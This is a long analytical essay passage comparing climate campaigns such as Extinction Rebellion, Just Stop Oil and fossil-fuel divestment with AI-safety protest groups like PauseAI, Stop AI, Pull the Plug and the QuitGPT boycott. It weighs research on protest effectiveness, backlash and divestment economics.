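New Zealand provides a rough test of the rule. On 27 September 2019 about 170,000 people there, 3.5 per cent of the population, joined a climate strike, and Greenpeace announced that this was "enough to change our world". The government stayed in power, and six weeks later parliament passed a law requiring net zero emissions of most greenhouse gases by 2050. But the government had introduced the bill in May, and the law kept a much weaker target for methane from farm animals, one of the country's largest sources of emissions.

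Within XR, the philosopher Rupert Read raised a different objection in 2019. He said the movements that passed 3.5 per cent had been trying to win over their whole country, not to reach that threshold, and that the huge crowds were a side effect. If he was right, XR was pursuing large crowds while neglecting the work of winning over the public that had produced them.

### The arithmetic for AI campaigners

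Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 per cent is 2.4 million. In the United States the threshold is about 12 million. The police put the London march against the Iraq war in February 2003 at 750,000, and Britain joined the invasion a month later. The joint AI protest in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, one eight-thousandth of the British threshold. The million marchers that PauseAI UK hopes for would be 1.4 per cent of the population.

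Stop AI cites the rule in its undated *Stop AI Proposal*. The group correctly notes that the research is about overthrowing tyrannical governments, then argues that the American government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. It says the statistic is meant only to show the power of peaceful protest, but in the next paragraph it plans to "hit that 3.5% population threshold" and so stop AI development.

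The group thinks this is possible because 72 per cent of Americans in a 2023 poll wanted AI development to slow down. But the rule counts only people who take part in protests, which demands much more than answering a poll. Stop AI also plans to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments. In China, 3.5 per cent of the population is nearly 50 million people, and the police would probably arrest the first protesters before a movement could grow to that size.

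The rule has become popular again with American activists who oppose the Trump administration. One organiser called it "kind of a golden rule" in *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025). These activists' campaign is more like those in the original data than XR's was, because they believe they are resisting an authoritarian government. A campaign to regulate AI companies is about as unlike those in the data as the campaign for a climate law.

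XR's record should encourage AI campaigners more than the 3.5 per cent rule does. Any influence XR had on the decisions of 2019 came from tens of thousands of people at most, less than 0.1 per cent of the population. It had help from scientists, schoolchildren and an official committee that had already worked out a policy.

### Campaigning against extinction

Hallam's strategy paper explains why XR put the word "extinction" in its name. He needed the message to have a strong effect on a small minority, not to persuade most people. The surge in PauseAI volunteers after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 fits Hallam's theory fairly well.

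People who respond to such a message may also be ready to take unusual risks. Stop AI tells potential recruits that their criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". The argument is valid if the danger is real and the protest has some chance of reducing it. But it could justify almost any sacrifice, so a group that uses it needs another reason to set limits. Stop AI says it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does, partly because it accepts Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that nonviolence works better.

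The word "extinction" also leaves the group open to questions about evidence, because climate scientists expect severe harm from warming but few predict the end of humanity. In October 2019 the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil pressed an XR spokeswoman, Zion Lights, for the science behind the claim that billions of people would die, and she could not provide it. She left the group the following year and became a campaigner for nuclear power.

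AI campaigners are in a better position here because they can quote people who build the technology, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. But his estimate of the risk is a personal judgement, and other researchers think the risk is negligible.

Urgency is harder to keep up. XR's 2025 deadline has passed, and Britain still emits hundreds of millions of tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Stop AI warned in its proposal that AGI might arrive within a year or two, and argued that being wrong would be fine, because a false alarm would do little harm and a late one could be fatal. But after a false alarm, members may have given up jobs or gone to court because they thought there was almost no time left, and outsiders will remember the prediction when they hear the next one.

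Such a movement also struggles to enjoy partial success. XR regarded net zero by 2050 as far too late, so its supporters had little reason to celebrate a law they had probably helped bring about. The New World warned that activists who saw no results would burn out. XR anticipated this and made a "regenerative culture" of rest and mutual support one of its principles. Its boats, music and costumes had a similar purpose, and researchers cited by Carvalho and Gardner think such props helped protect activists from exhaustion.

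It is hard to tell from XR's growth whether any of this worked. In *Spreading rebellion?*, Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain (2022) recorded when more than 1,100 local XR groups formed around the world. New groups appeared in bursts after the big protests, then very few formed between early 2020 and June 2021. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the pandemic was responsible, which is likely, since XR recruited through crowds and public meetings. But by then many of the places likely to have a group already had one, and a count of new groups cannot show how many people in existing groups had stopped taking part.

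Local groups seem to have been important to XR. About 85 per cent of participants in its London protests in 2019 belonged to one, so most had companions after the protests ended. AI campaigners who recruit through alarming posts online would need to provide similar groups. Commitment to the cause doesn't prevent quarrels. Morgan reports that Guido Reichstadter left Stop AI, which he had co-founded, in August 2025 amid internal disputes.

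### From climate assemblies to Pull the Plug

Frieda Lurken, who co-founded XR, brought its demand for a citizens' assembly to Pull the Plug, which she helped to start. The new group's joint march with PauseAI in February ended with a small version of such an assembly, in which protesters discussed their fears about AI in groups. Many mentioned data centres and water, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march, according to Transformer.

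Lurken told Transformer that people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe had to work together. Demanding a citizens' assembly suits such a coalition because its members don't first have to agree on what the assembly should decide. XR likewise used the demand to present itself as "beyond politics".

The assembly that Parliament set up after XR's protests shows that whoever writes an assembly's question can limit what it recommends. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members, chosen to resemble the population in age, education, region and concern about the climate. They heard from experts over six weekends in 2020 and voted on recommendations. But Parliament's committees had asked them how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, so they could not choose XR's date of 2025. Four-fifths of them supported taxing people more the further and more often they flew, but the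 government did not introduce such a tax.

Pull the Plug insists that an assembly's decisions be legally binding, which is a sensible response to that experience, but a promise to obey an assembly may not be enough. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France said he would pass on the proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. A British government could pass a law giving an assembly's decisions legal force, though a later Parliament could repeal it. Opponents would also ask why 108 unelected people should overrule MPs.

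Campaigners would also have to accept the result. After hearing from the experts, an assembly might choose protection for artists and stricter rules for data centres, but no pause. That would be a fair answer to Pull the Plug's demand, but Lurken's allies in PauseAI would still believe that everyone was in danger. A vote for a pause would bind only Britain, while most of the companies building frontier AI are in the United States.

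## Just Stop Oil, disruption and backlash

Extinction Rebellion gave up routine disruption in 2023 because it hoped to attract larger crowds. Just Stop Oil had already chosen the opposite course, in which a few dozen members could dominate the news for a week by climbing onto motorway gantries or throwing soup at a painting. The group emerged in February 2022 as a youth-led offshoot of Extinction Rebellion and similar organisations, according to The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped*. In March 2025 it announced that it had won and would end its protests. Fifteen of its members were in prison at the time, according to Corporate Knights' *The legacy of Just Stop Oil is that disruptive tactics work*.

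AI campaigners can draw hundreds of people to a march but not millions, so tactics that work with small numbers are tempting. Some members of Pull the Plug came from Just Stop Oil.

### From oil depots to tennis

On its website, Just Stop Oil demanded that the government immediately stop licensing or approving new projects to explore for or extract fossil fuels in the UK. It gave ministers until 14 March 2022 to comply. When they did not, its supporters blockaded oil depots, which were obviously connected to the demand.

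Later targets had less to do with oil. In October 2022 protesters glued themselves to roads in London, and police made more than 337 arrests in eleven days, according to Morning Star's *Climate activists block entrance to Downing Street* (2022). Two women threw tomato soup over the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In November protesters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, usually one or two to a gantry. The following summer they interrupted Wimbledon, an Ashes cricket match and a concert at the Proms.

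Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, measured press coverage and found that Just Stop Oil got far more than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. It got more attention than Extinction Rebellion even in April 2023, when Extinction Rebellion held a lawful protest at least a hundred times the size of any by Just Stop Oil.

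Much less of the coverage was about oil. The news database that Berglund and colleagues used filed almost as many of the articles under tennis as under climate change, and only about 14 per cent mentioned oil and gas licences. In April 2022, 19 of 27 Guardian articles about the group clearly stated its demand, compared with 2 of 34 in June 2023. When the researchers surveyed 250 people that July, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The sample was not representative, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

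The protests did bring climate change to the attention of people who might otherwise have avoided the subject. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with the usual total of about 157.

Some newspapers would probably have been hostile to Just Stop Oil whatever it did. The Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles about the group over two years. In the same period, the paper apparently excused the destruction of public property for a cause its readers liked. It wrote warmly about a man who sawed down cameras that enforced a charge on polluting cars in London, calling him a "masked maverick" and a father of two.

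### The claim to have won

In its closing statement, printed in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that its initial demand was "now government policy" and called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. The Labour Party had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences, and it kept that promise after winning the 2024 election.

But Labour was interested in the policy before Just Stop Oil existed. Dunne (2023), in *Factcheck*, traces that interest to 2021, when the party's leader, Keir Starmer, said he wanted a "hard-edged timetable" for ending exploration in the North Sea. That year the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, concluded that a path to net zero emissions by 2050 could not include new oil and gas fields. France, Denmark, Ireland and Portugal had already decided to stop issuing licences by the time Labour's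 plan became news in May 2023. A review led by a former Conservative energy minister had also recommended setting an end date. Starmer called Just Stop Oil "pathetic", and Labour had good reasons for its policy that were unrelated to the group's protests.

Labour also promised less than Just Stop Oil had demanded. The group wanted an end to consents for production as well as licences for exploration. Under Labour's plan, companies could keep using existing wells, and most projects already in development could go ahead. In November 2025 the government confirmed that it would not license exploration for new fields but would allow some new production in or next to existing ones.

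Two other claims in the closing statement are weaker. The group said that the courts had "ruled new oil and gas licences unlawful", but the rulings of 2024 and 2025 concerned approvals for particular projects. Officials had failed to consider the emissions from burning the oil and gas, and ministers could approve the projects again once they had considered them. Other campaigners had brought those cases. Just Stop Oil also said it had kept 4.4 billion barrels in the ground, more than 13 times the amount in Rosebank, one of the largest undeveloped British fields. New licences take 28 years on average to produce anything, so most of that oil would have stayed in the ground until about 2050 anyway, and a later government could still issue the licences.

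Just Stop Oil may have made oil and gas licences a more prominent issue. The number of articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, and these articles often followed coverage of the group. However, Labour's plan leaked in May, and at the end of July the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that he would issue more than 100 licences. Both events would have made news without any protest.

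The Conservatives used the group to attack Labour, which their energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July the opponents were ahead, mainly because Conservative voters had changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused the fall in support, since hardly anyone knew what it was demanding. This isn't quite convincing, because voters who disliked the group could turn against a ban once ministers had told them it was the group's idea. Still, support had recovered by February 2025, and the researchers' verdict that the group was "neither effective nor counterproductive" seems fair for public opinion on licences.

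Oscar Berglund also doubted that Just Stop Oil stopped because it had won. He suggested that policing and unpopularity might have more to do with it, according to Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest*.

### The activist's dilemma and the radical flank

Only 16 per cent of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. The underlying problem is that actions extreme enough to win attention, such as blocking roads or damaging property, also tend to lose sympathy. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff called this the *activist's dilemma* in a 2020 paper. In six experiments, people who read about such protests supported the movement less than people who read about milder ones, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. They thought the extreme actions were immoral and no longer saw the protesters as people like themselves.

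Defenders of disruption reply that it may benefit a movement's moderate groups rather than the group causing the disruption. A *radical flank effect* is the influence of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. White donors gave more to moderate groups as others became more militant. But donations alone cannot show that the militancy caused the increase, because radicals sometimes escalate in response to moderates' growing success.

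Experiments avoid that problem because researchers choose at random who hears about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 2,772 participants in all. Everyone read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, but always described the moderate group in the same way. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

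Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.15 when the first group had used radical tactics and 69.31 when it had marched peacefully. A common way to judge such a difference is to divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14.

That is a small effect, and it was the same size, 0.14, in the animal rights experiment. When the radicals in that experiment used radical tactics, their support fell by 0.95 points, more than the 0.24 points the moderates gained. People's views on eating meat and on climate policy did not measurably change.

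Radical tactics made the moderates more popular, but radical aims had almost no effect. The moderates were no more popular alongside a group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year than alongside one that allowed 15 years.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. They also warn that in real politics a movement's opponents may persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group.

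### A week on the M25

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, knew in advance about Just Stop Oil's plan to disrupt the M25 in November 2022. It had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The results appeared in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

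Between the two surveys, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, which Social Change Lab equated with 1.75 million people. But the UN's climate conference was taking place at the same time, so Social Change Lab checked whether support had grown more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points and identification with it by 0.14 points.

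By a rough calculation, the protests might account for only about a third of the rise in support. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by just 0.21 points on average, because most people had already heard of it. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.09 gives a rise in support of about 0.02 points, out of a total of 0.06. That would be some 600,000 of the 1.75 million new supporters, if the protests caused the change at all. They may not have, because people who started paying more attention to climate news that fortnight would have heard more about both groups.

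Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but small enough to be due to chance. There were signs that people who already cared about the issue became more supportive and sceptics less so.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which people read about protests such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure. Readers became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. Support for a moderate group did not rise. By contrast, Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain and found that disruption turned people against the activists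 but not against the wider movement or its cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

Nearly everyone who has studied disruptive groups agrees that they make themselves unpopular. Researchers disagree about how disruption affects support for the cause and for moderate groups, where the measured effects are small and seem to depend on how the study is designed. Participants in an experiment may know nothing about an invented group except the disruptive action they have just read about, and they answer within minutes. British voters, by contrast, had been hearing about climate change for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, and the share who told YouGov they were worried about it barely changed during the group's three years of protests.

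This should worry AI campaigners more than it reassures them. People who have not yet made up their minds about superintelligence are more like the participants in an experiment. If the first people they hear arguing for a pause are protesters blocking a road, their dislike of the protesters could more easily spread to the idea of a pause.

Public support can also be the wrong measure of a protest's success. Insulate Britain, a similar group, blocked roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes and later declared that it had failed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the group had nevertheless made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Officials who want to act on a neglected issue may need news coverage of it more than they need the protesters to be popular.

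### New laws and long sentences

Whatever the protesters achieved, they also faced harsher penalties and new restrictions. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act, passed in April 2022, set a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance and allowed courts to jail people for blocking a road, previously punishable only by a fine. The Public Order Act of May 2023 made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects or buildings if this could cause serious disruption. It also outlawed interference with major roads, railways and other important infrastructure, and allowed courts to ban some people from protests.

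Just Stop Oil can't have caused the first of these laws, which the government proposed in 2021 after protests by Extinction Rebellion and others. Ministers did use the group to justify the second. They then tried to lower the threshold for "serious disruption" to anything "more than minor", so that police could restrict more marches. The civil liberties group Liberty challenged the change, and the High Court ruled it unlawful in 2024. The government lost its appeal the next year.

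In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. Four others got four years each. All five had helped to plan the M25 protests, partly on a video call to recruit volunteers. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal considered the sentences of 16 climate protesters, which totalled 41 years. It cut six of the sentences by a total of about six years, reducing Hallam's to four years. It did not change the sentences of the two who had thrown the soup.

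The M25 protests may therefore have slightly increased support for Friends of the Earth, but five people were originally sentenced to a total of 21 years in prison over them.

Public support for such punishments depends on how pollsters ask. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about disruptive but nonviolent protest in general, such as blocking a road, only 29 per cent favoured prison. But in a 2024 survey about the Just Stop Oil sentences, a majority approved of them. The group's unpopularity made it easier to punish its members severely. Laws passed with one movement in mind also apply to later ones, so Pull the Plug would face the same offences if its members blocked a road in London.

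### Lawful and unlawful protest against AI

So far Pull the Plug has been much less disruptive than that. In September 2026 one of its members stood on a chair at a London conference and told the audience that the men in charge of AI were at best "completely incompetent". The clip got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Soon afterwards, others unfurled a banner at a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and staff wrestled them out of the room, according to Formosa Deportiva. These protests inconvenienced people in the AI industry rather than commuters, and their targets were obviously connected to their message. In both respects they were more like Just Stop Oil's protests at oil depots than its protests at tennis matches.

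Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global thinks the kind of direct action climate protesters used is "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from society and to let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. The evidence from Just Stop Oil supports his view of how the public would see the protesters, but it is much less clear whether other groups would suffer.

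In the United States, Stop AI has gone further than Pull the Plug. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. She is believed to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

### Threats and violence

The movement's worst publicity has come from people whom its groups had expelled or hardly knew. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, argued with its newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because he thought fear made people shut down. Kirchner allegedly hit Hall several times after being refused access to the group's money, and Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared, and one of its members warned the police.

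OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people called the police that day to say that Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Morgan reports that members of Stop AI knew of no specific threat. Friends said Kirchner had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister.

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public chat server. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting.

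Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but they still had to answer for him. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters wanted to talk about the firebomb. She told Goldman that the group was being "really smeared".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, accepts that Elmore never advocated violence, but argues that telling anxious young people that extinction is imminent can still radicalise some of them. Remmelt Ellen, one of Stop AI's own advisers, raised a similar concern after Kirchner vanished, begging fellow activists to stop saying that AGI "may kill us all by 2027". Campaigners can take this concern seriously without hiding what they believe. Confident predictions with specific dates go beyond the evidence and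 are the most likely to make a frightened person think that nothing lawful could work in time.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, drew the opposite lesson, that nonviolent groups are needed to give people "something other than violence to do". Two cases are too few to test either theory. Peaceful groups can at least notice when someone is becoming dangerous, and a member of Stop AI called the police about Kirchner.

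Other attacks had no reported link to either group. In April 2026 someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at planned data centres. That September, vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and painted "burn the data centers" on a wall. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, expects more such violence if governments ignore demands for a say over AI. He also warns against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate it.

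### Are there moderates to benefit?

When Just Stop Oil climbed the motorway gantries, Friends of the Earth was more than 50 years old and about half the public already supported it. Someone annoyed by the traffic could easily think of an environmental group they found more sensible. Someone annoyed by Pull the Plug may never have heard of PauseAI, which was founded in 2023.

People who have heard of PauseAI may confuse it with Stop AI, which has a similar name. Elmore says she threw Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI over their plans to break the law. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may gain more from the contrast with radicals if they publicly distance themselves in this way. But PauseAI's British branch marched with Pull the Plug in February 2026. Joint marches draw a larger crowd, but they also make it harder to persuade the public that the groups are different.

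PauseAI may not count as moderate either, since it wants to halt the most valuable work of some of the world's richest companies. In the experiments, radical aims hardly affected support for the moderate group, which gives campaigners little reason to hope that PauseAI's demand will make milder regulation look reasonable. The same evidence suggests that the demand need not stop PauseAI from benefiting if the public knows that it obeys the law and that other groups do not.

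The people best placed to gain may be outside the protest movement. Unions, children's charities and conservation groups are better known than any AI campaign and can ask for limits on AI without explaining who they are. The heads of AI companies can do the same. Dario Amodei of Anthropic already says the industry should slow down, and a voter who is worried about AI but dislikes protesters might trust him instead.

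## Fossil fuel divestment and pressure on AI companies

Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to restrain oil companies, while an older climate campaign tried to put pressure on the companies through their investors. In July 2012 Bill McKibben, the founder of the American climate group 350.org, wrote in Rolling Stone magazine that the fossil fuel industry had become "Public Enemy Number One". His group asked universities and other institutions to stop buying shares and bonds in fossil fuel companies immediately, and to sell their existing ones within five years. Campaigners call this *divestment*. They took the idea from the 1980s, when American universities sold shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa.

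Divestment could raise a company's *cost of capital*, the return it has to offer investors. It could also make the company less respectable, so that politicians, banks and job applicants avoid it. The fossil fuel campaign seems to have had almost no effect on the cost of capital, but some effect on how people talked about the industry.

AI campaigners now have a reason to care about both, because Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026. Universities can own the shares, and students can demand that their universities sell them.

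### Why selling shares does so little

Suppose an oil company earns $8 a year per share and a share costs $100, so a buyer gets a return of 8 per cent. A university then sells its shares and the price slips to $98. The company still earns $8 a share, so the next buyer gets 8 ÷ 98, or 8.16 per cent. Investors who don't object to oil, and who own similar companies that return 8 per cent, now have a reason to switch. As they buy, the price climbs back towards $100. The oil company has lost no money, because the university sold its shares to another investor.

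The share price matters to the company when it issues new shares. If the price stayed at $98, a new oil well returning 8.1 per cent would no longer be worth drilling, but one returning 9 per cent still would be. Campaigners would have to push the price down a long way, and keep it down, to stop many wells.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how far divestment actually moves the cost of capital. They say it depends on how much of investors' money avoids "dirty" companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely dirty and clean shares rise and fall together. A textbook model of investors who weigh return against risk combines these roughly as follows:

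extra return on dirty shares ≈ P × s ÷ (1 − s) × d × (1 − ρ²).

Here P is the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets, s is the fraction of money that avoids dirty shares, d is the dirty companies' fraction of the market, and ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. If ρ is close to 1, the two kinds are nearly interchangeable, and other investors will hold more dirty shares for almost no extra return.

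Berk and van Binsbergen put s below 2 per cent and d at about a quarter. With plausible values of 6 per cent for P and 0.93 for ρ, the extra return is 0.06 × 0.0204 × 0.25 × 0.135, or about 0.004 of a percentage point. Their own estimate is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which would cut the price of the $100 share by about five cents. They calculate that socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80 per cent of the market for divestment to have a significant effect.

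Many investment funds claim to be socially conscious, so 2 per cent may be too low. Berk also tried a trade group's much higher estimate, and the effect was still only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Market data are consistent with the model, as share prices hardly moved when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

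Other research does find that companies with poor environmental and social ratings pay more for capital. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes *The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium*, a 2019 study in which a markedly worse rating was associated with an extra return of 13 basis points a month, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. But divestment may not be the cause. Poorly rated companies may face more lawsuits or a future carbon tax, and investors would want a higher return for those risks even if nobody had divested.

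Selling also has a drawback for the campaign, because a university that sells its shares gives up its votes, probably to a buyer who cares less about the climate.

### Making an industry disreputable

In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) were just as doubtful that divestment would have much direct effect on oil companies. American university endowments had only 2 to 3 per cent of their assets in fossil fuel shares, and most would probably never sell them. In three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 of more than 1,000 candidate institutions had substantially divested. Coal companies looked more exposed, because fewer investors trade their shares. Bank loans were another weak point, since a few large lenders could make a risky new project hard to finance.

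Ansar and colleagues expected the campaign to do most of its damage through *stigmatisation*, in which a company gets such a bad name that others avoid dealing with it. A stigmatised company can lose contracts, licences and recruits, and politicians find it easier to pass laws against it. In almost every divestment campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa, campaigners successfully lobbied for restrictive laws. If investors come to expect a carbon tax, they will pay less for oil shares whether or not they care about the climate. Stigma could therefore raise a company's cost of capital even though selling shares does not.

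This is plausible, but the past cases don't show that divestment caused the laws. Anger about apartheid produced both the campus campaigns and the American sanctions of 1986, and the sanctions might have passed without the campaigns. Stigma also seldom closes an industry. Tobacco companies remained very profitable, and Ansar and colleagues expected fossil fuel companies to survive too, though they thought a few would take most of the blame.

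Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for the campaign's influence by using software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They summarised the results in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. As coverage of divestment grew, milder ideas such as a carbon tax gained ground, as did the term "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. Business magazines and the governor of the Bank of England picked up this financial language. Schifeling and Hoffman call this a radical flank effect, like the one researchers looked for in Just Stop Oil's protests. But the effect had limits, and Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism" spread much less.

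In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate debate*, Hoffman says the campaign took marginal issues and "made them mainstream". He may be giving it too much credit. The financial think tank Carbon Tracker had published its analysis of unburnable carbon in 2011, and McKibben used its figures in his article. The idea might have reached the Bank of England without McKibben, though it probably would not have reached students on hundreds of campuses. The wider debate also did not lead Congress to pass a carbon tax.

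Views about what is respectable can also change back. In 2021 many of the world's largest banks joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. Ansar and colleagues had recommended something similar, a shared set of principles that would make fossil fuel projects harder to finance. The biggest American banks left around the time Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the alliance closed that October. A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work days after BlackRock, the largest of them, left. Republican officials had accused such groups of breaking competition law. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face the same accusation, which is one reason for campaigners to seek a law instead.

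### What makes a company vulnerable

The supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients had brands to protect and an easy substitute in ordinary soya, and their decision hurt Monsanto further up the supply chain. Oil companies are harder to hurt in this way. A driver who boycotts one brand of petrol buys nearly the same product from another, so total oil use stays the same. A company is also vulnerable if its staff can refuse to do the work or its shareholders can vote out its directors.

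AI companies seem to offer campaigners several of these openings. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that billions of emitters contribute to climate change, whereas a handful of companies build frontier AI.

AI companies have also made many public promises about safety. Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to be worst for companies that said one thing and did another. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments were voluntary, so the signatories could embarrass the company but could not penalise it.

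### The boycott of ChatGPT

A few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January 2026. They were angry that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency screened job applicants with a tool based on OpenAI's technology. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users.

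The boycott grew much larger at the end of the month because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) put at $200 million.

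QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million supporters. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure includes people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its users.

Lee (2026) gives better evidence in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, using data from the app data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. On 2 March, more of them downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Use of ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but part of that may have been normal for a weekend, because they were down only 2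 per cent on the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

These figures cover only a few days and don't show whether people came back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that the company would add wording against domestic surveillance to its contract. The boycott may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also facing criticism from many other people.

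Leaving ChatGPT may be harder than leaving a brand of drink, because people have built it into their work and private lives, as TechRadar's *QuitGPT* argues. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that many already used two or three services. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 came from ChatGPT. The sample is small and probably overrepresents enthusiasts.

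Easy switching helps a boycott grow, but it is a problem for anyone trying to slow AI down. Shoppers who rejected GM tomato purée bought ordinary purée, whereas people who rejected ChatGPT mostly had other AI companies to go to, and QuitGPT's own website suggested alternatives. The boycott sent customers to Anthropic, which is also racing to build more powerful systems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge in customers shows Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may be closer than critics had assumed. That may be true of surveillance and weapons, the issues in the dispute, but nobody has yet tested whether customers would reward a company for training its next model more slowly.

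### Large customers and suppliers

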